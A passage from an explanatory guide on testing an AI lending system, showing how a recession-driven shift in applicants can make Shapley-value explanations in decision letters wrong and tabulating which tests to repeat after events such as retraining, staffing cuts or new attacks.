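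Such a shift can make explanations wrong even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a recession lowers applicants' average income from €3,500 to €3,000. For an applicant who earns €3,000, the Shapley value of income changes from −1 to 0. If the lender's program still uses last year's averages, the lender will send this applicant a letter wrongly stating that their income counted against them compared with other applicants.

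Some events call for repeating every test, and others only for repeating some:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The lender retrains the model, changes its instructions or connects a new data source, or the supplier updates it | All tests |
| The applicants change, for instance after a recession or a new advertising campaign | Accuracy, fairness and faithfulness, with a new comparison group |
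| The lender changes its letters or its explanation method | Faithfulness, understanding, applicants' success in challenging decisions, and privacy |
| Managers cut the time per file or replace experienced staff | The reviewers' test with planted errors |
| The lender wants to use the system for a more serious decision | The comparison with the higher threshold, and any tests that the old use didn't require |
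| Researchers publish a stronger attack | Security and privacy |
| Successful complaints increase, or someone finds a false letter | The tests that should have caught the problem, on new cases |

The lender should also schedule a full retest, for example once a year, because a supplier may update a model without telling its customers.
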